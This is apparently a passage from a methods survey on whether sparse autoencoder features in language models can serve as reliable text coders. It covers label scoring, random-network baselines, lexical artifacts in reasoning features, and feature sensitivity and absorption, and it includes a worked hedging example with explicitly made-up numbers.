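People can do the same kind of task as the scoring model. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, showed three annotators a label and two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one with a similar meaning that did not activate it. The annotators had to pick the activating text using only the label. Each annotator judged 50 features, so guessing would get 25 right on average.

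The team compared five sources of labels. SAEExplainer is their own model, trained to write labels that another model can use to produce texts that activate the feature. Activation Oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations. The other three sources are sets of labels from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features. A different language model wrote each set. The last column of the table below assumes that an annotator either knows the answer or guesses.

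| Source of label | Average correct out of 50 | Share known, allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 31.00 | 24% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 37.33 | 49% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |

The default labels did badly in this test. One of the paper's examples is a feature in Gemma 2 9B with the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about an HTML template, written to fit this label, did not activate the feature, but a text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. A researcher who relied on the default label would mistakenly think they were counting discussions of programming in general.

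The top two methods differ by only three answers in 50, which could easily be chance with three annotators. The test may also favour SAEExplainer somewhat. Its training rewards labels that lead to the strongest possible activations, and He and colleagues observed that optimizing further for this seems to narrow a label's meaning. Since the activating text in the human test was always a strong example, a label that ignored weak activations would score no worse. The paper reports the annotators' average score but not how often they agreed with each other.

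Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test features without using labels. They adapted a method from topic-model research in which people look for the word that doesn't belong to a topic. The rater sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. If the four have something recognisable in common, the rater should be able to find the intruder, even if nobody can put the common property into words.

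The authors themselves rated 56 features from SAEs for a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% on passages from the top tenth of activation strengths. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30%, close to guessing, on one in seven. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87.

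Paulo and Belrose compared these human scores with automatic ones for the same 56 features. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the intruder test, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Some of this gap is expected, because fuzzing and detection also depend on the label, and a recognisable feature can have a bad label. The human scores are also noisy, with only 10 to 20 trials for most features. Still, a detection score seems a fairly weak guide to whether people can see what a feature responds to.

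There is better evidence that language models can stand in for people when both do exactly the same task. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, had three annotators repeat the scoring model's task on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched those of the scoring model, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time. This rate is hard to interpret if most passages do not activate the feature, just as percentage agreement misleads on rare codes. The correlation between the human and automatic scores was 0.74. The experiment tested the scoring model but not the choice of passages. If the passages are too easy, a broad label will score highly with both people and GPT-5-mini.

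Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, asked two researchers with experience of SAEs to rate descriptions of 40 features, independently and without seeing the automatic scores. The researchers' pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.826 (kappa is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, older than Krippendorff's alpha but related to it). But they were judging, with the evidence in front of them, whether a description explained how a feature's inputs relate to its effects on the model's output, which is a very different task from reading a chatbot's answer and deciding whether it hedges.

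The choice of raters is a weakness in several of these studies. Paulo and Belrose, who served as raters themselves, knew what SAE features tend to look like, and members of the research team also annotated examples for the human check in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). People without that experience might do worse, though researchers are probably the right raters if the question is only whether an expert can find a pattern.

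### Random networks and random dictionaries

If label scores measure something a language model has learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and compared fuzzing scores for 100 features per SAE with those for the trained models.

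In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the team fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector, with fresh noise every time the token occurred. Scores then fell to near chance, so the test can at least give a low score.

A random network can score well because it still receives the same vector each time the word "perhaps" occurs. An SAE can learn a feature for "perhaps" from this. The labelling model will describe that feature correctly, and its high score will be justified. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

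A feature that does no more than a word search can still score high, so the high scores for random networks are not really mistakes. This is a problem for someone who chose an SAE expecting it to distinguish different uses of "may".

In a March 2025 update to *SAEBench*, a set of eight kinds of evaluation for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs on the trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model generally scored significantly higher, except on a test of whether removing the features for one category leaves classifiers for other categories intact. The researchers also warned that most of their measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same language model. The result is somewhat reassuring about SAEs but does little to support the fuzzing score. Several of the SAEBench measures concern more than labels, such as how well features separate a person's profession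 from their gender, and those should be harder for a random network than recognising a word.

A later set of baselines keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one part held at or near its random starting values:

- With a *frozen decoder*, each feature's direction is random and stays fixed.
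- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which texts activate each feature are random. Training still sets the cut-off for activation and the decoder.

For each SAE, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features, and a separate copy used each label to sort 50 activating passages from 50 non-activating ones. Guessing would score 0.50. In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. Scores were also close on picking a single feature to predict a category of text (0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for the trained SAEs) and on making targeted edits to the model's factual statements (0.73 and 0.72).

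These numbers make SAEs look worse than they are, because the strongest baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction that training favours, whereas two unrelated directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.02. Both frozen-decoder baselines also train the encoder, which determines when a feature is active.

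The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for coding text, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Training therefore makes a feature's activations much more recognisable. But 30% of the 73,728 features in such an SAE is still around 22,000. Someone searching that many for a hedging feature could well find one with a suitable label and a decent score, even though no training had led it to respond to hedging. Korznikov and colleagues similarly note that when single features are used for prediction, some out of tens of thousands will match a category by chance.

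They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active far more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If SAEs trained on real models behave the same way, they are more likely to have a good feature for something common, like hedging, than for something rare, like harmful advice. The exact percentages would probably differ for real models, because the artificial directions were active independently of each other and real concepts aren't.

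Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and not as a verdict against SAEs. That seems right.

### Telling similar features apart

A researcher who searches an SAE for "hedging" will probably find several features with similar labels and have to choose among them. Discriminant validity requires that if the labels differ, the features differ in the same way.

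In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined five coffee-related features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their labels include "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, they chose ten words or short phrases that should fit it best, such as "Pinot Noir" for the first and "WiFi" for the second. They then measured how strongly each feature activated on each of the five sets.

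The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms. On the terms chosen for coffee's cultural significance, the general feature "mentions of coffee and related terms" scored 4.16, while the feature meant to match them scored 1.09. The feature for wine and coffee was also weak on the terms chosen for it, because it depends heavily on context. It was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after phrases like "cup of", including in "cup of poison".

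Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand, and a phrase with no surrounding text is an odd input for a feature that relies on context. The experiment shows that the differences between labels can be mostly noise, even when each label is roughly right about the general topic, but not how common the problem is. They also found three features in different layers that were all labeled "references to coffee" but activated on different parts of the same passage about coffee.

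Many features have identical labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines features that people had labelled by hand for an earlier study. Of these features, 82.1% had the same label as at least one other feature, and 40.3% had the same label as at least nine others. The labels averaged three words, which limited how many distinct labels there could be. Some of the repeats are features from different layers, where duplication is harmless if the features respond to the same thing. But when a paper reports results for "the hedging feature", readers cannot tell which feature was used unless the paper also gives the layer and number.

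More specific labels make it less common for features with dissimilar directions to have similar labels. In a test by He and colleagues on the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions, 15.9% of the pairs had labels in the most similar 10% when using Neuronpedia's default labels, compared with 3.7% when using SAEExplainer's. The share would be 10% if labels were unrelated to directions.

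Better labels cannot help if the SAE has split one property across several features. Zhang and Wang use the term *feature sharding* for cases where several features have nearly the same direction but activate in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature activated after "the" and another after possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations affected its output similarly. Yet both were active at only seven of the 366 positions where at least one was active. About 21.5% of feature pairs with closely aligned directions were active in largely separate places.

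If an SAE splits hedging across features, one feature might respond to first-person hedging and another to hedging in reported speech. Both could have good labels and high scores, but a researcher who used only one of them would underestimate hedging in a chatbot that mostly used the other form.

Zhang and Wang also found that the features with the largest share of the total activation tend to be slightly harder to describe. They gave a language model a label and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the passages by activation. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model succeeded 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically significant but too small to justify avoiding those features.

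### From a label score to a coded document

A good label score means that someone who knows the label can usually tell passages that activate the feature from unrelated passages. This helps in shortlisting features, but coding whole documents with one involves several further steps that the score does not test.

A feature can have a higher error rate on chatbot answers than in label tests because the answers are longer. Label tests often use passages of 32 tokens, while an answer may have 640, or 20 times as many. Suppose a hedging feature is wrongly active on 2% of short passages without hedging, which would barely affect its label score. The usual rule codes an answer as hedged if the feature is active on any token. If the errors are independent, the feature stays inactive on an unhedged answer with a probability of $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, so about a third of unhedged answers would be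 coded as hedged. Real errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower that share, but it could still be far above 2%.

The passages used to label features and score those labels typically come from general web text. Chatbots have habits that are rare there, such as closing with an offer of further help or suggesting that the user see a doctor. A label that is accurate for web text could therefore be wrong for most of a feature's activations on chatbot answers.

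The scoring model applies its own definition of "hedging", which can differ from the codebook's. If a codebook excludes "may" in safety warnings but the feature activates on it, the label can keep its high score even though the feature breaks the coding rule in every warning that uses the word.

Comparing the feature's codes with those of people who have learned the codebook would test all of this together. No published study appears to report alpha between an SAE feature and trained human coders on whole texts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work, but it uses images. It matches features to concepts that people have already marked in pictures, then checks the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. A similar study of hedging would need a codebook, two trained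 coders and, by the rule of thumb in the previous section, around 500 answers. This would take perhaps a few weeks for one feature, which is slow compared with automatic labelling but ordinary in content analysis.

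## False alarms: features that respond to words and not to meaning

Comparing a feature's codes with those of trained coders would show how often the feature is wrong, but not why. To find out why, researchers can change a text's wording while keeping its meaning, or the reverse, and check whether the activations change. Researchers have found many false alarms this way, which are activations on texts that lack the property in the label. A false alarm caused by particular words or formatting is called a *lexical artifact*.

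The most thorough tests so far concern features for reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several groups have looked for SAE features that represent this reasoning. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from the vocabulary that such models use when they reason. Other groups compare reasoning text with ordinary text and pick the features whose activations differ most. But reasoning text also uses certain words more often, such as "wait" and "let me", so a feature that responded only to "wait" would do well in this comparison.

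Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether features chosen by such a comparison respond to anything more than wording. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- *Reasoning specificity*: it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
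- *Non-spurious correlation*: it does not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- *Semantic invariance*: its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the text in a different style but keeps the logic.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours cue words

Ma and colleagues first give a theoretical reason to expect lexical artifacts. They suppose that the activation vector of a piece of reasoning has two parts:

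$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that nearly always accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps, and $b$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is random, has a typical length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions.

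They then give the SAE every advantage. It has one feature for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles to each other, so without a sparsity penalty it would rebuild $h$ perfectly. With the original L1 penalty, the best code $z$ minimises

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions. Because the directions are at right angles, each feature can be solved separately. The penalty moves every feature's value towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any value smaller than that becomes exactly zero.

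The cue has only one direction, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once and keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The variation has to share its strength among $k-1$ directions, which leaves each with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. If $k$ is large, nearly all of these values are below the cut-off and vanish. The theorem puts a limit on how much of the variation survives, measured by the expected sum of its squared values:

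$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the cut-off divided by the typical size of one value. For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue keeps a value of 0.8, or 64% of its squared strength. If the variation spreads over 100 directions, $u$ is 2 and at most 5.4% of the variation's squared strength remains. With 400 directions, $u$ is 4 and less than 0.01% remains.

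Similarly, if the TopK rule allows $K$ active features, the share of the variation that survives is at most $\frac{K}{k-1}\,(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2)$, or about 2% for ten active features and 10,000 directions.

The model is heavily idealised, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. Real SAE directions overlap, and a trained encoder only approximates the best code. Most of the SAEs they tested come from Gemma Scope 2 and use learned cut-offs, which neither version of the theorem covers.

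The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that $g$ averages out to zero, which means that different pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. If the model had a direction for, say, giving up on a plan, and this direction were active whatever the wording, the penalty would preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". So the theorem applies to a property with no stable direction, and experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning is such a property.

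### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues compared two collections of reasoning text, solutions to hard mathematics problems and answers to general questions, with ordinary web text from a corpus called the Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and pooled each feature's activations by taking the maximum.

They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For bell-shaped distributions, a $d$ of 0.8 means that a random text from the higher group has a higher value than a random text from the lower group about 71% of the time, compared with about 56% for a $d$ of 0.2. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, they took the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates.

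For each candidate, the team listed the tokens on which it was most active in reasoning text. They inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary texts and measured $d$ again, this time between the ordinary texts with and without the insertion. They tried eight ways of doing this, including putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text and inserting short phrases. The largest effect determined a feature's class. Here are the results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B:

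| Reasoning texts | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| General questions | 33 | 8 | 15 | 44 |

Of the study's 14 main configurations, the mathematics row is the most favourable to reasoning features. Insertion moved 45 of the 100 candidates there, and up to 90 in the others. The remaining eight of the full study's 22 configurations added three more models and two other ways of ranking features, and insertion moved between 43% and 96% of the candidates in those.

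"Moved" covers a wide range of effect sizes. Across the 14 main configurations, 44% of the 1,400 results were large effects, 12% medium and 18% small. A feature with a small effect can still do quite well at separating reasoning from ordinary text with added cue words.

The average activation also overstates the effect of insertion on most features. In the mathematics row, the average was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after a few tokens were inserted and 558 on reasoning text, so insertion closed 94% of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. But a minority of features with very large activations dominate that average. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap in medians.

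Ma and colleagues do not report a control with neutral words, although any added text can affect activations. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding context to a prompt, or wrapping it in a new format, changed the set of active features more than small local edits did. In the mathematics row, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of features, and that changes the context of every later token. With 500 texts in each group, chance is unlikely to explain even the small effects, but some of them might come from the disruption rather than the particular words, though the large effects are harder to explain this way.

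### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some features hardly respond to a few inserted tokens but might still respond to a longer phrase or a style of writing. To test for this, Ma and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it strongly, and asked for a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

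- *False positives*: texts without reasoning that fit the hypothesis. One counted as a success if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on reasoning text.
- *False negatives*: paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts. One counted as a success if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was genuine.

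One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on the word "I" in reasoning such as working out how many marbles Olivia has. Gemini hypothesized that the feature responds to the phrase "First, I need to". It wrote a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table", and the feature was about as active on that text as on the arithmetic. When Gemini rewrote the marble problem to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", the feature did not activate. The feature responds to a stock phrase, so a text search would detect the same thing just as well.

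In the 14 main configurations, 364 candidates had shown little or no response to insertion. The team tested up to 20 per configuration, 248 in all, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine. It also rejected all 126 tested in the other eight configurations. Common explanations were planning phrases, formal academic wording and technical vocabulary.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated cue words from reasoning in a more controlled way. They searched a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for features that respond to five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (changing a plan after an obstacle). A language model rewrote each test passage twice, once with the reasoning but without its cue words, and once with cue words but without the reasoning. They scored each feature by averaging how often it activated on the reasoning without cue words and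 how often it stayed inactive on the cue words without reasoning.

The two ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, scored 46.6% and 25.9%. A feature that never activated would have scored 50%. The low scores partly reflect the test's design, because the passages without reasoning had to contain words known to activate those two SAEs. Three versions of another kind of SAE, which encodes the average activation of a whole passage, scored between 59% and 64%, but nobody had picked the test words to activate them.

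The result also depends on how activations are pooled. For the backtracking feature of one ordinary SAE, Wang and colleagues averaged the activations within blocks of 128 tokens before taking the maximum, and set a new threshold to match. This raised the share of passages with only cue words on which the feature correctly stayed inactive by 24 percentage points, but lowered the share of original backtracking passages it detected by 31 points.

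### How far the result reaches

We cannot infer a feature's error rate from the finding that none of the 248 features was genuine. Even a feature with a specificity of 96% produces a false alarm on one in 25 texts that contain no reasoning, and a search with a language model will probably find three such false alarms before long. Human coders and word lists would fail a test like this too. The counterexamples are strong evidence against the claim that a feature tracks reasoning regardless of wording. To count reasoning in a particular collection of texts, a researcher also needs to know how often the cue words occur there without reasoning.

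Some of Gemini's counterexamples are also debatable. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning is about assembling a bookshelf. The writer says, "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece," and then looks for pre-drilled holes to find out. Many people would call that reasoning. For another feature, a supposed paraphrase of reasoning about AI ethics just states that the risks are greatest during data collection, so it drops the reasoning as well as the cue words. The paper describes no check by human coders and has no codebook for reasoning, so we can't tell how many counterexamples would pass such a check, although the stock-phrase examples would.

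The selection method probably favoured lexical artifacts. Mathematical solutions and web pages differ in topic, format and authorship as well as in reasoning. Cutting the reasoning texts to 64 tokens may also have favoured opening phrases such as "First, I need to". In the Gemma 3 models, the lists of 100 candidates from the two reasoning collections had only 11 to 32 features in common, and they should have overlapped more if the candidates had mostly tracked reasoning in general. The results are therefore weaker evidence about features chosen in other ways, for example by comparing texts on the same topic that differ only in whether they contain reasoning.

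Lexical artifacts matter less for some constructs than for others. A text about coffee will usually contain coffee words, so a feature that responds to those words is mostly measuring the topic. Style is largely a matter of wording too. Several of the features that Gemini rejected are wrongly labeled "reasoning" but could be good measures of something else, such as how often a chatbot announces its plans in the first person. Tone is harder to measure from words alone, because sarcasm can use the same words as praise.

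Wording alone can't settle whether an answer is deceptive or harmful, because that depends on the facts and the likely consequences. Features for deception and harm therefore seem at least as prone to false alarms as features for reasoning. Hedging is tied more closely to wording, since people mostly hedge with a fairly small set of words, but those words also have other uses.

Wang and colleagues roughly estimated how common the problem is among features in general. They drew 1,000 features at random from an ordinary SAE and gave a language model ten strongly activating passages for each. The model classified only 17.2% as having a stable meaning that no simple rule about words or formatting could explain. The figure was 34.8% for the best of the SAEs that encode whole passages. Researchers may have better odds when they search for a feature by its label instead of picking one at random.

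Ma and colleagues also leave open whether a group of features could track reasoning when no single feature does. Some evidence suggests that groups preserve meaning better. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Gemma 3 27B to compare the sets of features active at the end of each of 300 English sentences with the sets for paraphrases. The overlap, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.63. It was 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. English and Russian use different words and alphabets, so the higher overlap is unlikely to come from wording alone.

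A group of features isn't always a good measure. Twenty features that each respond to a different planning phrase would cover more phrases than one feature, but they still wouldn't measure reasoning. A researcher should test the combined code in the same way as a single feature.

### Testing a feature labelled "hedging"

Anyone who codes text with an SAE can adapt these tests. The example below uses made-up numbers for a feature labelled "hedging". The codebook defines hedging as writers marking their own factual claims as uncertain. The researcher has already set the threshold using other texts.

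#### Inspect the top tokens

The researcher runs a thousand chatbot answers through the reader model and adds up the feature's activation on each token. If "may", "might", "could", "perhaps" and "possibly" account for 82% of the total, the feature may be responding to those words and not to hedging. This isn't proof, because a good hedging feature would also be active on these words much of the time. A good hedging feature might also look like a punctuation feature, if it is active on the full stop after a hedged sentence.

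Ma and colleagues' results show why the list is not enough. On mathematics texts in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, only 32% of the candidates had more than half of their activation on their top 30 tokens, yet insertion moved 90% of them. On general questions in layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B, 78% of the candidates met that threshold, but insertion moved only 64%.

#### Insert the words

Dropping loose tokens into a text produces nonsense that no chatbot would write. For coding, it is better to add a natural sentence in which the word has another meaning, and to add a neutral sentence of the same length as a control. The researcher takes 200 answers that people have coded as not hedged and puts each sentence in the same place:

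| Version of the 200 unhedged answers | Answers with the feature active |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 (4%) |
| Neutral sentence added | 12 (6%) |
| "May" added as the name of the month | 14 (7%) |
| "May" added to give permission, as in "You may use either pan" | 104 (52%) |

The feature distinguishes "may" used as a hedge from the month of May, but not from "may" used to give permission. If a chatbot often tells users what they may do, the feature will make it look uncertain.

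Tests like this work best with near misses. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), features for a token's first letter covered 25–90% of tokens that had the letter second but not first, depending on the letter, but only 3–27% of tokens that had it in neither position. Testing on randomly chosen tokens would have hidden much of the problem. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) similarly look for sentences that are close to the activating ones but do not activate the feature, because these better expose labels that are too broad.

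#### Delete the words

Next, the researcher takes 100 hedged answers that activate the feature and removes the hedges, so that "It may keep for four days" becomes "It keeps for four days". This removes the hedging and the cue word together, so the test cannot show which of them the feature was responding to, but it can reveal a third cause. If the feature is still active on 22 of the edited answers and most of those are about medicines, it is probably responding partly to the topic. Deleting a neutral word from the same answers instead shows how much any small edit changes the activations.

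#### Paraphrase

The researcher also rewrites hedged answers without the usual words, turning "It may keep for four days" into "Four days, though I wouldn't swear to it". Someone who knows the codebook but not the activations should confirm that each rewrite still hedges. This check would have removed the debatable cases in Ma and colleagues' study. If the feature doesn't activate on most of the rewrites, it depends heavily on particular words and will also miss a lot of real hedging. In a TopK SAE, however, the feature may instead have dropped out because other features became stronger.

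#### Compare with a keyword count

Edited texts show what can trigger a feature, but not how often that happens in real answers. For this the researcher needs a random sample with human codes. Suppose people code 500 answers and find hedging in 100. A list of hedging words, written beforehand, codes an answer as hedged if it contains any of them. The table splits the sample by whether an answer contains a listed word:

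| Answers | Hedged | Feature active on hedged | Not hedged | Feature active on unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 80 | 72 | 120 | 54 |
| Without a listed word | 20 | 6 | 280 | 6 |

The word list finds 80 of the 100 hedged answers but gives 120 false alarms, while the feature finds 78 and gives 60. Krippendorff's alpha with the human codes is about 0.33 for the list and 0.55 for the feature. The feature is clearly the better coder, but 0.55 is still too low to support conclusions about hedging.

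The answers that contain a listed word are the most informative, because the feature can do better than the list on them only by using context. It stays inactive on 66 of the 120 answers that contain a hedging word but do not hedge. If it had been active on 110 of them, it would have done little more than a word search while using more compute, and the researcher should have used the list, which anyone can read and correct.

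## Missed cases: texts that have the property but do not activate the feature

A feature can give few false alarms and still miss many of the texts a researcher wants to count. These misses are harder to notice than false alarms because researchers usually get to know a feature by reading passages that activate it, which never include the missed texts. For example, the passages that activate a "harmful requests" feature could all be harmful requests, but reading them would not show whether the feature activates on every such request or on one in ten.

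In 2024, Anthropic researchers looked for missed cases by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to a few concepts. Anthropic had already presented features for these concepts as clear examples, including features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. According to the researchers' report on Transformer Circuits Thread, these three features were inactive on most snippets that contained the concept. One missed snippet, which Claude had rated 10 for neuroscience, was about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue.

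The researchers then looked for the features that activated on the most snippets rated 9 or 10. For brain sciences, this was a feature for experimental methods in studies of people, which would also activate on many medical papers that aren't about brain sciences. The search worked better for tourist attractions, where a feature for the history of such places activated on every highly rated snippet.

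### Measuring sensitivity without a label

When a feature fails to activate on texts that fit its label, the label may be too broad. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu avoid this problem by not using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including ten from among those that activate it most strongly. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for new texts that share their common traits and vary about as much. The feature's sensitivity is the share of ten such texts that activate it.

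The team tested 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

A feature might also fail this test because GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check, annotators judged 102 items without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating passages, compared with 83% of the 24 passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The texts therefore seem mostly suitable, although some may have given the feature too little context. Eight features with high label scores had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the team suspects that the new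 texts began too abruptly with the words meant to activate the feature.

The results leave out most of the SAE's features. To be tested, a feature had to activate on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens, and still activate on at least 90% of its passages after the team cut them to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 51% of the features in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. In the smaller SAEs from SAEBench, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the second filter and 0.98 after it. The 0.98 covers only the features that passed, while the 0.83 is probably too low for coding whole answers, because some features need more context than a short passage provides.

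A feature with a sensitivity of 0.98 may find fewer than 98% of hedged answers, because the new texts in the test resemble passages that already activate the feature. The hedging feature from the earlier example, which activates only on medical advice, would pass this test easily because GPT-4.1-mini would write more hedged medical advice. Anthropic's test started from the concept instead, which probably explains much of the difference between its results and these. A researcher who wants to count hedging needs a test like Anthropic's that starts from the codebook's definition of hedging.

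Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity on average. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often the features activate.

### Splitting and absorption

Some misses happen because of *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE divides a general property among several specific features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Splitting is fairly easy to spot, because a researcher looking for punctuation will find all three.

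*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, an SAE might have a feature labelled "mathematics" that activates on geometry and statistics but not on algebra, because an "algebra" feature activates there instead. If 30 of 100 mathematical answers are about algebra, the mathematics feature could miss all 30, and nothing in the passages that activate it would reveal this.

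The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a token in a text about algebra has the activation vector $m + a$, where $m$ is the direction for mathematics in general and $a$ is the direction for whatever is particular to algebra. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. An SAE with one feature for each direction has to activate both. But training can give the algebra feature the combined direction $m + a$ and leave the mathematics feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, and if feature directions all have length 1, the L1 penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$.

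Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one direction active only when a more common one was also active, just as a text about algebra is also about mathematics. The feature for the common direction stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered.

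"A is for Absorption" describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" activates there instead, and its direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction. With that part removed, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The paper reports this problem, called absorption, in every SAE tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

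First letters are an unusual thing to measure, and misses on single tokens matter less if a researcher takes a feature's maximum activation over a document. The general mathematics feature is probably still active on some tokens in an answer about algebra, such as "theorem". But if an answer's only hedge is one "perhaps" and the feature for hedging is inactive on that token, the measurement will miss the hedge entirely.

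### The dispute over measuring absorption

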